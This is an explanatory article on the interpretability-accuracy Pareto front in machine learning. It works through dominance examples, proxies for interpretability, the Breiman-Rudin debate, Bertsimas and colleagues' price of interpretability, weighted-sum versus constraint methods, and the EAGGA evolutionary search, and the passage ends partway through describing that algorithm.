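# The interpretability-accuracy Pareto front for explainable models: what the term means and how it is measured

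## What the interpretability-accuracy Pareto front is

In machine learning, an interpretability-accuracy Pareto front is the set of models that no available alternative beats on interpretability or predictive performance without being worse on the other. Interpretability means, roughly, how well a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to a prediction. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and engineers draw the same kind of front when two goals conflict, such as making a beam both light and strong. A hospital might use an interpretability-accuracy front to decide how many extra wrong predictions it would accept in return for a risk score that a doctor can check by hand.

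*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) points out that some researchers write about accuracy and interpretability while others write about performance and explainability, and that much of the literature assumes a trade-off between the two qualities. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) calls that trade-off a central theme of explainable AI, or XAI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. A Pareto front is one way to measure the trade-off, whose existence and size depend on the data and on what one counts as interpretable.

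### Dominance, with six models

An objective is a quantity to be made as small or as large as possible. Suppose a hospital wants to minimize two objectives, the number of features a model uses (inputs such as a patient's age) and the model's error (the share of wrong predictions on cases it did not learn from). One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front of a set of models consists of the members that no other member dominates.

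| Model | Features used | Error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30% | none |
| B | 4 | 27% | none |
| C | 5 | 22% | none |
| D | 8 | 25% | C |
| E | 12 | 18% | none |
| F | 20 | 17% | none |

C uses three fewer features than D and also makes fewer errors, so a hospital that cares only about these two objectives has no reason to pick D. In every other pair, the model with more features makes fewer errors, so the front consists of A, B, C, E and F.

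Nothing in the definition ranks those five. Going from A to C costs three features and removes eight percentage points of error, while going from E to F costs eight features and removes one point. A nurse with a paper form might settle on C, and a bank with computerized records on F. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes this the reason for computing a front at all: optimizing a single weighted combination of objectives returns one answer, and a front lets the user see the exchange rate before choosing. (Running the weighted optimization again and again with different weights is itself one way to find points on a front, and researchers who want to compare whole fronts often use hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed bad reference point.)

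The definition also guarantees a trivial trade-off. If the models on a two-objective front are ordered by number of features, the error must fall at every step, because a model with more features and no less error would not be on the front. A published front therefore slopes downward by definition, but researchers can learn from how steep the slope is, where it levels off, and whether the models that people can follow lie on the steep part or the level part. If one model were both the simplest and the most accurate, the front would be a single point.

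### A front belongs to a search

If we add a seventh model, G, with 4 features and an error of 21%, the front becomes A, G, E and F. G dominates B because it has the same number of features and a lower error, and it dominates C and D because it has fewer features and a lower error. A better training algorithm, or a longer run of the old one, could produce a model like G and so remove B and C from the front, even though they haven't changed and had looked like the best models available for their size.

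A model that ignores every feature and predicts the more common outcome for everybody also belongs on the front, at the far end, because no model can use fewer than zero features. Its error might be 40%. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of what makes simple models understandable, counts such constant functions as maximally interpretable. No hospital would use one, so a model's place on the front is only a weak reason to use it.

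Changing the measure of interpretability can change which models are on the front, just as adding a model can. Suppose C is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that uses only five features but tests them repeatedly and has 40 end points. Suppose the other five models are weighted sums with one weight per feature. If we count parts instead of features, where parts are the weights in a sum or the end points of a tree, then A has 2 parts, B has 4, D has 8, E has 12, F has 20 and C has 40. E now dominates C, with fewer parts and a lower error, and no model dominates D. C therefore leaves the front and D joins it, although the models and their errors haven't changed. Membership depends only on how the measure orders the models, so replacing the number of parts with its logarithm would change the shape of the curve but not which models are on it.

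The measured error rates are also uncertain. On a test set of 500 cases, the one-point gap between E and F is five cases, and the standard error of each error rate is about 1.7 points. Another sample of 500 could easily give E a lower error rate than F, and F would then no longer be on the front.

A reported front is what one search found on one dataset, using one pair of measures. Large classes of models contain too many candidates to check them all. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* approximates its front with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores options branch by branch and concentrates on the promising ones. The method guarantees only that its answers are locally optimal, but in the paper's experiments they were close to answers guaranteed to be globally optimal.

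The same term also appears with other objectives on the axes. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) plots a "Pareto frontier" of running time against explanation quality for methods that explain an already trained model. Its own method lies on the frontier in four of six cases. For one dataset, the plots omit the slowest method, which took more than three hours while the others all took under 20 minutes. The omission doesn't change which of the other methods are on the frontier, because the slowest method cannot dominate a faster one. But if its explanations were the best, the omitted method belonged on the frontier too. Comparing two fronts therefore requires checking both axes and which methods were included.

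### The models that a front compares

A black-box model is one whose route from input to prediction a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons for this: the function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. A large neural network is a black box because it is too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is secret, though the formula might be quite simple. Only complexity matters for an interpretability-accuracy front. A model can be too complex to follow even when its parts are readable. A random forest, for example, trains perhaps 100 decision trees on altered copies of the data and combines their votes. A person can read each tree but still cannot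 explain compactly why the vote came out as it did. The black box usually sets the accuracy benchmark for the other models, so a poorly tuned one makes them all look good by comparison.

An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches a prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model that obeys field-specific constraints to make it easier for people to understand. Examples include small decision trees, sparse linear models (weighted sums with few features), and generalized additive models, or GAMs, which add up one learned curve per feature. An explanation fitted to a black box afterwards, by contrast, is a second, simpler model. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the black box, whether or not the black box is correct. Rudin observes that fidelity can never be perfect, since an explanation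 that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. A front of explanations scored by fidelity therefore measures something different from a front of interpretable models scored by error, even when both axes are labelled "accuracy".

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) applies the idea of an interpretable model to images, where individual inputs are pixels that mean nothing by themselves. Its first stage is a neural network that predicts concepts people have named, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak", from the image. Its second stage, usually a much simpler model, predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from the concept scores alone. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one, and see how the label changes. The first stage remains a black box, so a person can follow only the second stage, and only if the scores carry no information beyond the concepts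 they are named after. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Koh and colleagues named the design in a 2020 paper, which Rudin and colleagues list among computer vision methods that gain interpretability without losing accuracy.

### Three ways to score interpretability

Error is easy to define with labelled test cases, but there are no equivalent labels for interpretability, which researchers have scored in three quite different ways.

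Most fronts measure interpretability by a proxy, a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model, such as the number of features, leaves in a tree or rules in a list. The usual defence of these counts is psychological. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two, and concludes that sparsity is often a useful measure for structured data (tables in which each column has a meaning). Proxies are easy to compute, and different laboratories will get the same number when they apply the same proxy to the same model. But a proxy that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

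A direct test of interpretability shows people the model and measures what they understand. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned such tests when it launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Gunning (2016) listed candidate measures in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that presented the programme to bidders. Users might rate an explanation for clarity, predict what the system will do next, identify its weaknesses, or perform their own task with and without the explanation. Evaluators would also check whether the users' trust was well placed. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how it helps human users. Testing every model on people is impractical in a search that compares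 thousands of candidates, and the results depend on who the subjects are and what they already know.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a well-known classification of evaluations of interpretability. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues summarise it in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) as three approaches, two that rely on human judgement and one that uses a proxy task instead. They complain that none of the three produces numbers for comparing techniques. Their complaint is about methods for explaining black boxes, and it is fair there. Interpretable models can be compared on many numbers, such as how many features they use, but it is unclear whether a model with nine features is harder to follow than one with seven.

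The remaining way is to rank whole families of models by opinion. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and random forests F. His evidence for the A+ was a single anecdote from a project on delays in Colorado's criminal courts. He explained a large tree to a group of judges, then overheard one tell another that he had always known the people in a certain district were dragging their feet. A ranking is enough to define a Pareto front, because dominance needs only an order, but the slope of that front means nothing. Ranking by family also gives the same grade to a tree with five leaves and a tree with five thousand. Räz notes that a tree allowed to grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however intricate, but by then it is too large for anyone to read.

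### Why simple and interpretable are different things

Räz shows that interpretability is not the same as simplicity, although Breiman treated the two as synonyms when he wrote "simplicity (interpretability)". Räz takes interpretability to be the degree to which people grasp the function that a model computes, and he examines two families of models that people generally consider easy to grasp. In a linear model, f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, a given change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so a person who understands the model at one point understands it at all of them. The output of a small decision tree is constant within a region and jumps at the border. It need not rise or fall steadily with any input, and a person who knows the output in one region can't infer it in the next. People grasp the tree from the top down, through the diagram of its splits. The two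 families share almost no mathematical property that could define "simple", and both are easy to grasp because each has a form of presentation that suits it.

Räz uses these cases and two others to identify four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. They do not reduce to one score, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. A small tree may combine four or five inputs in a single path, which is a high degree of interaction, and still be easy to read. A GAM allows almost any curve but forbids interactions, while multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds its function from straight-line pieces, allows interactions but forbids elaborate curves. Nobody has a theory of which restriction helps a reader more. A similar problem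 arises within MARS, whose procedure for choosing the final model adds a penalty for extra variables to a penalty for extra splits. Räz finds no theoretical ground for the relative weights of the two.

Plotting interpretability on a single axis implicitly fixes such a rate. The alternative is to treat each measure as a separate objective, but with more objectives, one model is less likely to dominate another. All six models above are on the front when judged on features, parts and error together, so the comparison rules none of them out.

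### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent a standard decision-tree method and the random forest, was mainly criticizing how statisticians model data, not writing about interpretability. He estimated that 98% of them assumed some simple random process, such as a linear regression with noise, had produced the data, and then drew conclusions from the fitted formula. The other 2% treated the mechanism that produced the data as unknown and judged an algorithm by its predictions on new cases, which he thought was the right approach. One lesson he drew from their work, which he called the Occam dilemma, was that the most accurate predictors are generally not the simple, interpretable ones.

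To measure the difference in accuracy, he compared random forests on ten datasets with single trees grown by CART, a 1984 method he had co-developed. The forests cut error from 12.4% to 3.4% on printed letters and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. His best argument does not depend on the size of these gaps. He argued that a formula that predicts badly describes its own mechanism rather than nature's, so people draw clear but wrong conclusions from it. He recommended getting an accurate predictor first and then studying it for what it can reveal about the data. For someone whose goal is information about the world, he saw no dilemma between accuracy and interpretability.

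The chart that most people now associate with the trade-off came from DARPA. The agency's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one extreme and decision trees at the other. The chart appears in the slides that Gunning showed the day after the call went out. It ranks about fifteen families of technique by opinion on two axes, prediction accuracy and explainability. The axes have no units, and the positions are not based on any dataset. DARPA was fairly open about this. The slide is labelled "notional", and Gunning and Aha described the chart the same way in 2019, as did Turek, a successor of Gunning's at DARPA, in the 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

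DARPA argued from the history of AI that performance and explainability are in tension. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and failed on the complexities of the real world. Researchers succeeded when they let machines form their own internal representations from data, which people cannot read. If the power and the opacity have the same source, we should expect them to occur together. DARPA still thought the tension could be reduced. It wanted to fund techniques that would be more explainable at a given level of performance, which in Pareto terms means finding models that dominate the existing ones.

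Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replied that it is a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She reprinted the chart as a fictional depiction and asked what experiment could have produced it. She argued that it would be unfair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she wrote, complex classifiers and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance once the data are properly prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs to predict rearrest. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate.

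These examples could be cherry-picked, but Rudin (2025) gives a general argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Its main premise comes from Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models will usually come within 1% of the best. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and used it to argue against statisticians who believed their particular formula was the true one.

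Rudin uses the existence of many about equally good models to argue against the Occam dilemma. When outcomes are noisy, so that two people with identical records may fare differently, models generalize less well, and analysts have to use simpler classes of function. A larger share of the models in those classes are about equally good. If there are enough good models to fill a neighbourhood in the space of functions, and if simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, then that neighbourhood will contain a simple function nearly as accurate as the rest. On this account, Breiman missed it because he looked only at linear models and CART trees. His table showed that CART could not find an accurate small tree, and he concluded that none existed. But CART picks its splits one at a time by rule of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree of a given size. That search was infeasible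 in 1984 and now takes seconds or minutes.

The argument is sound where its conditions hold, but "about equally good" may mean a difference of half a point of error or two points, and a hospital with a million patients would notice which. In terms of the Pareto front, Rudin claims that on noisy tabular data the front is nearly level from quite small models upward. This allows for a small loss of accuracy, but the claim can't be used to predict how small for a given dataset. Rudin also says the argument does not apply to computer vision and language, where labels are close to deterministic (a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair) and very complex networks dominate. For images, she instead claims that designers can build interpretable networks that are just as accurate.

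The two sides partly agree about sparsity. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially for extremely small models, and deny only that it generally trades off against interpretability. This is consistent with Räz, who treats sparsity as one of several ingredients of interpretability. The distinction also makes their denial hard to test, because if a front drawn with some proxy shows a large loss of accuracy, a defender can always answer that the proxy did not measure interpretability.

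Rudin's other main argument is that readable models help people repair the data, a benefit that a front cannot measure. For years she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included dispatchers' free-text notes and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that on any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The large improvements came when the team could read a model, notice that something in it made no sense, and repair the data. The power company's engineers could help because they could read the models too. A front drawn on the first version of that dataset would have shown almost no difference in accuracy between a readable model and an unreadable one.

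## Sparse linear models and the price of interpretability

Counting features gives the same score to any two linear models that use equally many, even if one is much easier to explain. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, proposed a finer measure. They start from the way people usually present a linear model, one coefficient at a time, and score how well the unfinished model fits the data at each stage. A Pareto front then shows the "price", which is the accuracy a user gives up for a better interpretability score.

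### A model as the end of a path

Every model m in this framework has a cost c(m), which measures how badly it fits the data. For a linear model the cost is usually the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. For a decision tree it can be the number of misclassified cases.

An interpretable step is a change small enough to explain in one go. In a linear model, a step changes one coefficient, so adding a feature is a step because it changes that feature's coefficient from zero. In a decision tree, a step splits one leaf into two. A path of length K is a sequence of models m₁, m₂, …, m_K, each one step away from the model before it. The path starts from an empty model m₀, which has no splits or has all its coefficients at zero. The user decides what counts as a step. For example, someone who wants a scoring sheet that a nurse can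 add up by hand could allow only whole-number changes.

Many paths can lead to the same model. Bertsimas and colleagues give each path an interpretability loss, where lower is better, and define a model's interpretability loss as the lowest loss of any path that leads to it. The simplest such loss is the number of steps in the path. For a linear model, this is the number of nonzero coefficients, which is the usual feature count, and for a tree, it is the number of splits.

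Their main example of what the step count misses is a toy regression that predicts a child's age from height and body weight. The two features are rescaled to a common spread and have a correlation of 0.9. Least squares gives

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight,

with an MSE of 0.25, against 2.04 for the empty model. Heavier children are older on the whole, but the negative sign means that of two children of the same height, the heavier one tends to be younger. The first three paths below all end at this formula. The fourth is greedy, meaning that each step makes whichever single change lowers the MSE most, and it stops after two steps at a different model.

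| Path | MSE after each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Height 2.12, then body weight −0.94 | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Body weight −0.94, then height 2.12 | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Height 1.70, then body weight −0.94, then height raised to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Greedy, two steps | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.81 |

The first two paths tie on step count, but the first step of the second path implies that heavier children are younger. This is wrong when height is unknown, and the MSE after that step is more than twice that of the empty model. The path that sets height to 1.70 needs an extra step to reach the same formula, but its first step is far more accurate than that of either other path.

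### Which losses are coherent

To compare paths in general, Bersimas and colleagues write down the cost after each step, c(m₁), c(m₂) and so on, and fill the rest of the list with zeros once the path has ended. They call a loss coherent if it meets two conditions:

- Two paths with the same list of costs have the same loss.
- If every entry in one path's list is at most as large as the matching entry in the other's, the first path's loss is no larger.

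The second condition is Pareto dominance applied to the steps of an explanation. It implies that removing the last step never makes a path less interpretable, because a zero replaces that step's positive cost. Under any coherent loss in the toy example, starting with height is at least as interpretable as starting with body weight. Coherence doesn't settle whether the greedy path is better than starting with height 2.12, since the greedy path has a lower cost after one step but a higher one after two. Bertsimas and colleagues think the answer depends on the user.

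They therefore propose a family of losses with one adjustable number, γ:

L_γ = γ·c(m₁) + γ²·c(m₂) + … + γᴷ·c(m_K).

With γ = 1, the loss is the plain sum in the last column of the table, so the three-step explanation of the full formula has a lower loss than both two-step ones. A larger γ gives later steps more weight, which penalizes long paths. Once γ passes about 1.14, the path that starts with height 2.12 has a lower loss than the three-step path. As γ goes to infinity, models are ranked by number of steps, with ties going to the model with the lower error. For linear models, this again means ranking by number of features.

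As γ goes to zero, the first step outweighs everything after it, and the greedy path comes out as the most interpretable. (The theorem as printed says only that the difference between two losses has a limit of at least zero, which is trivial because both losses shrink to zero. The proof contains the useful result, that for small enough γ the path with the lower cost at the first step where they differ has the lower loss.)

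The same formula can distinguish between trees with the same number of splits. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two trees that classify two species of iris by petal length and width. Both have three splits and misclassify 2 of 50 flowers, but only one largely separates the species with its first split. With γ = 1, that tree's loss is 9, with 2 errors from the finished tree and 7 from the two unfinished ones. No other tree of the same depth with 2 errors has a lower loss.

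### The front of the toy regression

With γ = 1 and the MSE as the second objective, the toy problem's front has several separate pieces. The empty model has a loss of 0 and an MSE of 2.04. The only one-step model on the front uses height alone, and its loss and MSE are both 0.42. The next models on the front need two steps and begin at a loss of 0.78 and an MSE of 0.35. From there the front is a continuous curve down to the full formula, the three-step path in the table, which has a loss of 1.28 and an MSE of 0.25. Three-step paths replace two-step paths on the curve at a loss of about 1.2, and they lower the MSE by less than 0.003.

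The greedy two-step model isn't on the front. If the first step sets the height coefficient to 1.41 instead of the greedy 1.27, the MSE is about 0.02 higher after one step but about 0.04 lower after two, so the total loss is lower too. If we counted features instead, the front would have three points, with an MSE of 2.04 for no features, 0.42 for one and 0.25 for two. In both versions, nearly all the gain comes from the first feature.

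Using this loss as one axis of a front is a problem because it is computed from prediction errors, so the two axes partly measure the same thing. Suppose children's ages were less predictable and every MSE rose by 1. With γ = 1, the loss would rise by 1 for every one-step path and by 2 for every two-step path, although the formulas would be just as easy to read. Losses from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Bertsimas and colleagues also assume that people read models step by step and dislike inaccurate beginnings. This is plausible, but they do not test it on readers.

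On real data, they start from an existing model that predicts the average test scores of Californian schools from the share of pupils who qualify for reduced-price lunches. Its MSE is 0.122, and the best linear model with all ten features has an MSE of 0.095. Their path reaches 0.097 in four steps. The first adds the district's average income and leaves the MSE at 0.122, the second shrinks the lunch coefficient from −0.87 to −0.59, and the last two add the share of pupils learning English and the spending per pupil. A greedy method would not have taken the first step, because its benefit appears only in later steps.

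In a companion paper, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) compared a path with the LASSO, a standard method that produces sparse models by penalizing the total size of the coefficients. They predicted the daily number of bike-share trips over 731 days and assumed that a planner was equally likely to want any number of features from one to seven. The average MSE was 0.145 for the path and 0.150 for the LASSO models. The path also takes fewer numbers to write down, seven in total, while seven separate models with one to seven coefficients need 28. The accuracy comparison slightly favors the path, because an exact search for the best model with each number of features can choose every coefficient afresh and so could not have had a higher MSE than the path at any size. The path's advantage over such a search is that each model extends the previous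 one.

### Two ways to trace a front

Researchers usually find the points on a front by solving many single-objective optimization problems. The weighted-sum method minimizes c(m) + λL(m) for many values of λ, where c(m) is the model's cost, L(m) is its interpretability loss, and λ is the weight on that loss. The constraint method minimizes c(m) among the models whose interpretability loss is at most some cap, for many caps. Every model that minimizes the weighted sum for a positive λ is on the front, but the weighted-sum method can miss other models on the front.

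In the hospital example, the weighted-sum method misses model B. If the penalty is λ percentage points per feature, A scores 30 + 2λ (its error plus λ for each of its two features), B scores 27 + 4λ and C scores 22 + 5λ. B scores lower than A only if λ is below 1.5, and lower than C only if λ is above 5. No penalty satisfies both conditions. The method selects F for penalties below 0.125, then E up to about 0.57, C up to about 2.67, and A beyond that. Minimizing error with a cap of four features does select B, because only A and B meet the cap and B has the lower error.

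B lies above the straight line between A and C, which passes through an error of 24.7% at four features. A hospital could achieve this average by using A for a third of its patients and C for the rest, so B is the worse choice if only averages matter. But if the form has room for only four features, the hospital can't use C, and relying on the weighted-sum method would lead it to choose A, which makes three more errors per hundred patients than B.

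The same thing happens in the toy regression. Bertsimas and colleagues compute its front with the weighted-sum method and mark the part that the method misses, which is mostly the start of the two-step curve, with losses from about 0.78 to 0.86.

How much can this cost? Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, answer this for trees that hand over some of their cases to a black box. Their two objectives are the error on the training data and the share of cases handed over. They searched every dataset of seven points with two yes-or-no features for the one where the weighted-sum method does worst. In that dataset the label is 1 exactly when the two features are equal:

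| First feature | Second feature | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tree may make only one split, and the black box is always right. If the tree splits on the first feature, the branch for 0 holds three points and gets one wrong, and the branch for 1 holds four points and gets two wrong. Splitting on the second feature gives the same numbers. Each branch can either predict or hand its points to the black box, which gives four trade-offs, all on the front: hand over 0 points and make 3 errors, 3 points and 2 errors, 4 points and 1 error, or all 7 points and no errors.

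With a penalty of λ errors per point handed over, the option with 3 handovers and 2 errors beats the one with no handovers only if λ is below 1/3, and beats the one with 4 handovers and 1 error only if λ is above 1. No λ meets both conditions, so the weighted-sum method never selects this option. If a user can accept at most three handovers, the constraint method returns a tree with two errors, while the best tree from the weighted-sum method makes three. The difference is one point in seven, or about 14% of the data.

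Schwartz and colleagues then enlarge the example. For any whole number k of at least 2, they put k − 1 points in the first row and k in each of the others, for a total of 4k − 1. With at most 2k − 1 handovers, the constraint method makes k errors and the weighted-sum method makes 2k − 1. The difference in their error rates is (k − 1)/(4k − 1), which is 23% for k = 10 and approaches 1/4 as k grows.

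They built these datasets to make the gap large. On many random datasets they found a much smaller gap or none, and in their experiments the two methods' overall scores differed by less than 0.3 points. The weighted-sum method is often much easier to compute, because a penalty lets a program decide about each end point of a fixed tree separately, while a cap applies to all the end points together. The weighted-sum method is still common. *CLARITree* (2026), for example, varies a penalty per end point to get regression trees of different sizes and then plots their accuracy on test data. Such a plot summarizes the trade-off reasonably well, but a gap in it does not mean that no good model of the missing size exists.

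### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

The fronts for the toy regression and the seven-point dataset both use error on the training data, which almost guarantees a trade-off. A model that may use five features can always ignore one, so the best five-feature model fits the training data at least as well as the best four-feature model. But a hospital cares about error on new patients, where the larger model can do worse.

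Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse when this happens. They assume only that someone has marked some of the models in a large class as interpretable, without defining the term. They then compare two learners that each pick the model with the fewest training errors, one from the whole class and the other from only the interpretable models. A cap on the number of features is one way to mark models as interpretable, so each point found by the constraint method is an instance of their problem.

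The expected error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which a learner with unlimited data would find. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model using a finite sample. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, and may raise it by excluding the best model. But it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that could fit the sample by chance.

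Standard theory bounds the estimation error by a multiple of √(d/m), where m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. (The full bound has another small term for the chance of an unlucky sample.) The interpretable part of a class never has a larger d than the whole. Suppose that the best possible error is 15% in the large class and 17% in the interpretable one, and that the estimation errors shrink at the rate of the bound:

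| Training cases | Large class | Interpretable class | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 + 6 = 21% | 17 + 2 = 19% | accuracy rises |
| 2,000 | 15 + 3 = 18% | 17 + 1 = 18% | accuracy stays level |
| 100,000 | 15 + 0.4 = 15.4% | 17 + 0.1 = 17.1% | accuracy falls |

These invented numbers cover the main cases that Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish. When data are plentiful, estimation error hardly matters, so restricting the model class lowers accuracy by as much as it raises approximation error. Even then, accuracy doesn't fall if the interpretable class contains a model about as good as the best one overall, which is what Rudin expects on noisy tabular data. When data are scarcer, the restriction can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. In the first row of the table, the model from the large class is both less interpretable and less accurate, so it isn't on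 the front.

The linear models in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation* (2026) fitted the training data better as they became less sparse. However, the models from the paper's exact method clearly overfitted, and a form of sparsity made them more robust.

A smaller class is not always easier to learn. The √(d/m) rate applies in general, but when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound can shrink at the much faster rate d/m. With 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, a large class with d = 100 that contains such a model has a bound of 0.01, while an interpretable class with d = 10 that doesn't has a bound of about 0.03. Restricting the choice to the interpretable class would then raise the approximation error and might not lower the estimation error. This could well happen in image recognition, where labels contain little noise.

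The argument shows that every outcome is possible, but it can't be used to predict which one will occur on a given dataset, because nobody knows the approximation errors in advance. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) gives a more specific result about approximating a target classifier with combinations of simple rules. If any nontrivial guarantee limits how complex the approximation needs to be, some fixed complexity is enough for every data distribution and every desired accuracy. For such targets, the front reaches any accuracy at a finite size, though a combination of that size may be too large for anyone to read.

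Dziugaite and colleagues also assume that the judgement about which models are interpretable doesn't depend on the training data. If an analyst trains several models, looks at them and keeps the ones that make sense, this assumption fails and the bounds no longer apply directly. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### The cost of searching a restricted class

Even when an interpretable class contains an excellent model, finding it can be hard. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. A doctor could read a rule such as "over 70 and a smoker, or diabetic and short of breath, or already in intensive care". With n yes-or-no features, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough to identify a good rule. But no algorithm can reliably find one in time that grows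 only as a power of n unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may write its answer differently. Any rule of this form is equivalent to a long list of clauses that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three conditions to be true. A program can find such a list quickly by keeping every clause that no positive example violates. However, with 20 features there are 64,000 possible clauses, so the list can be far too long to read. The number of examples needed also grows with n³ instead of n.

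Practical methods for sparse models have similar limits. The exact algorithm in *The Price of Interpretability* handles about ten features and ten steps. On a dataset with six features, it took 5 seconds, while a heuristic that improves one or two steps at a time found the same path in 0.02 seconds. The exact method in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation* hit its time limit in most cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse decision tree, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method but took up to a hundred times as long. When a search stops early, the avoidable errors that remain look the same as accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model.

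## Searching for a front among tabular models

The weighted-sum and constraint methods solve a separate optimization problem for each point on a front. An evolutionary algorithm instead improves the whole front at once by keeping a population of candidate models and creating new candidates from the better ones. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, used an evolutionary algorithm called EAGGA to search for accurate and interpretable models of tabular data. EAGGA trains its candidates with XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost normally produces a black box, but EAGGA restricts which features the trees may use and how they may combine them.

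### What the search counts

Schneider and colleagues score interpretability with three proxies, each running from 0 (simplest) to 1:

- NF is the share of the available features that the model uses. A feature counts as used if changing its value alone can change the prediction.
- NI is the share of feature pairs that interact. Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.
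- NNM is the share of features with a non-monotone effect, where a higher value sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it.

Suppose a hospital records ten features, and its risk model uses age, smoking, blood pressure and body temperature. Age and smoking interact. Temperature has a non-monotone effect, because both fever and hypothermia are dangerous. NF is 0.4, NNM is 0.1, and NI is 1/45, or about 0.02, because ten features form 45 pairs. If smoking also interacts with blood pressure, NI rises to 3/45, because the measure also counts age and blood pressure as a pair, whether or not they interact. Counting these implied pairs penalizes models that combine three or more features at once.

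A model with an NI of 0 is a GAM, so a person can plot it as one curve per feature. The curves can still be jagged, since NNM only measures whether each one changes direction. None of the measures counts trees, and XGBoost could use up to 5,000 of them. Räz lists four obstacles to understanding. The measures cover the number of inputs and the interactions well and the shape of single curves crudely, but they don't cover the size of the model. Schneider and colleagues concede that a model with low scores can still be complex, but argue that it is much easier to summarize.

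They also count a feature as monotone only if it was constrained to be monotone during training. They chose not to test the fitted curves because such tests can err. An ordinary XGBoost model has no such constraints, so all its features count as non-monotone, even those whose curves happen to rise steadily.

### Groups of features

To control all three measures directly, a search would have to decide which features to include, which pairs may interact, and which effects must be monotone. With 72 features, the pairs alone require 2,556 yes-or-no decisions. Many combinations also conflict. An excluded feature can't interact with anything, and a feature constrained to be monotone may stop being monotone if it interacts with an unconstrained one.

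EAGGA avoids these conflicts by sorting the features into groups. One group holds the excluded features. Features in each of the other groups can interact only with each other, and they share one monotonicity setting. A candidate consists of a grouping plus ten ordinary XGBoost settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. The disadvantage is that if a grouping allows age to interact with smoking, and smoking with blood pressure, it must also allow age to interact with blood pressure.

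### How the population evolves

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It creates 100 candidates. Quick screening tests make it more likely to include features that are informative on their own, to group pairs that seem to interact, and to require monotone effects where the data suggest them.
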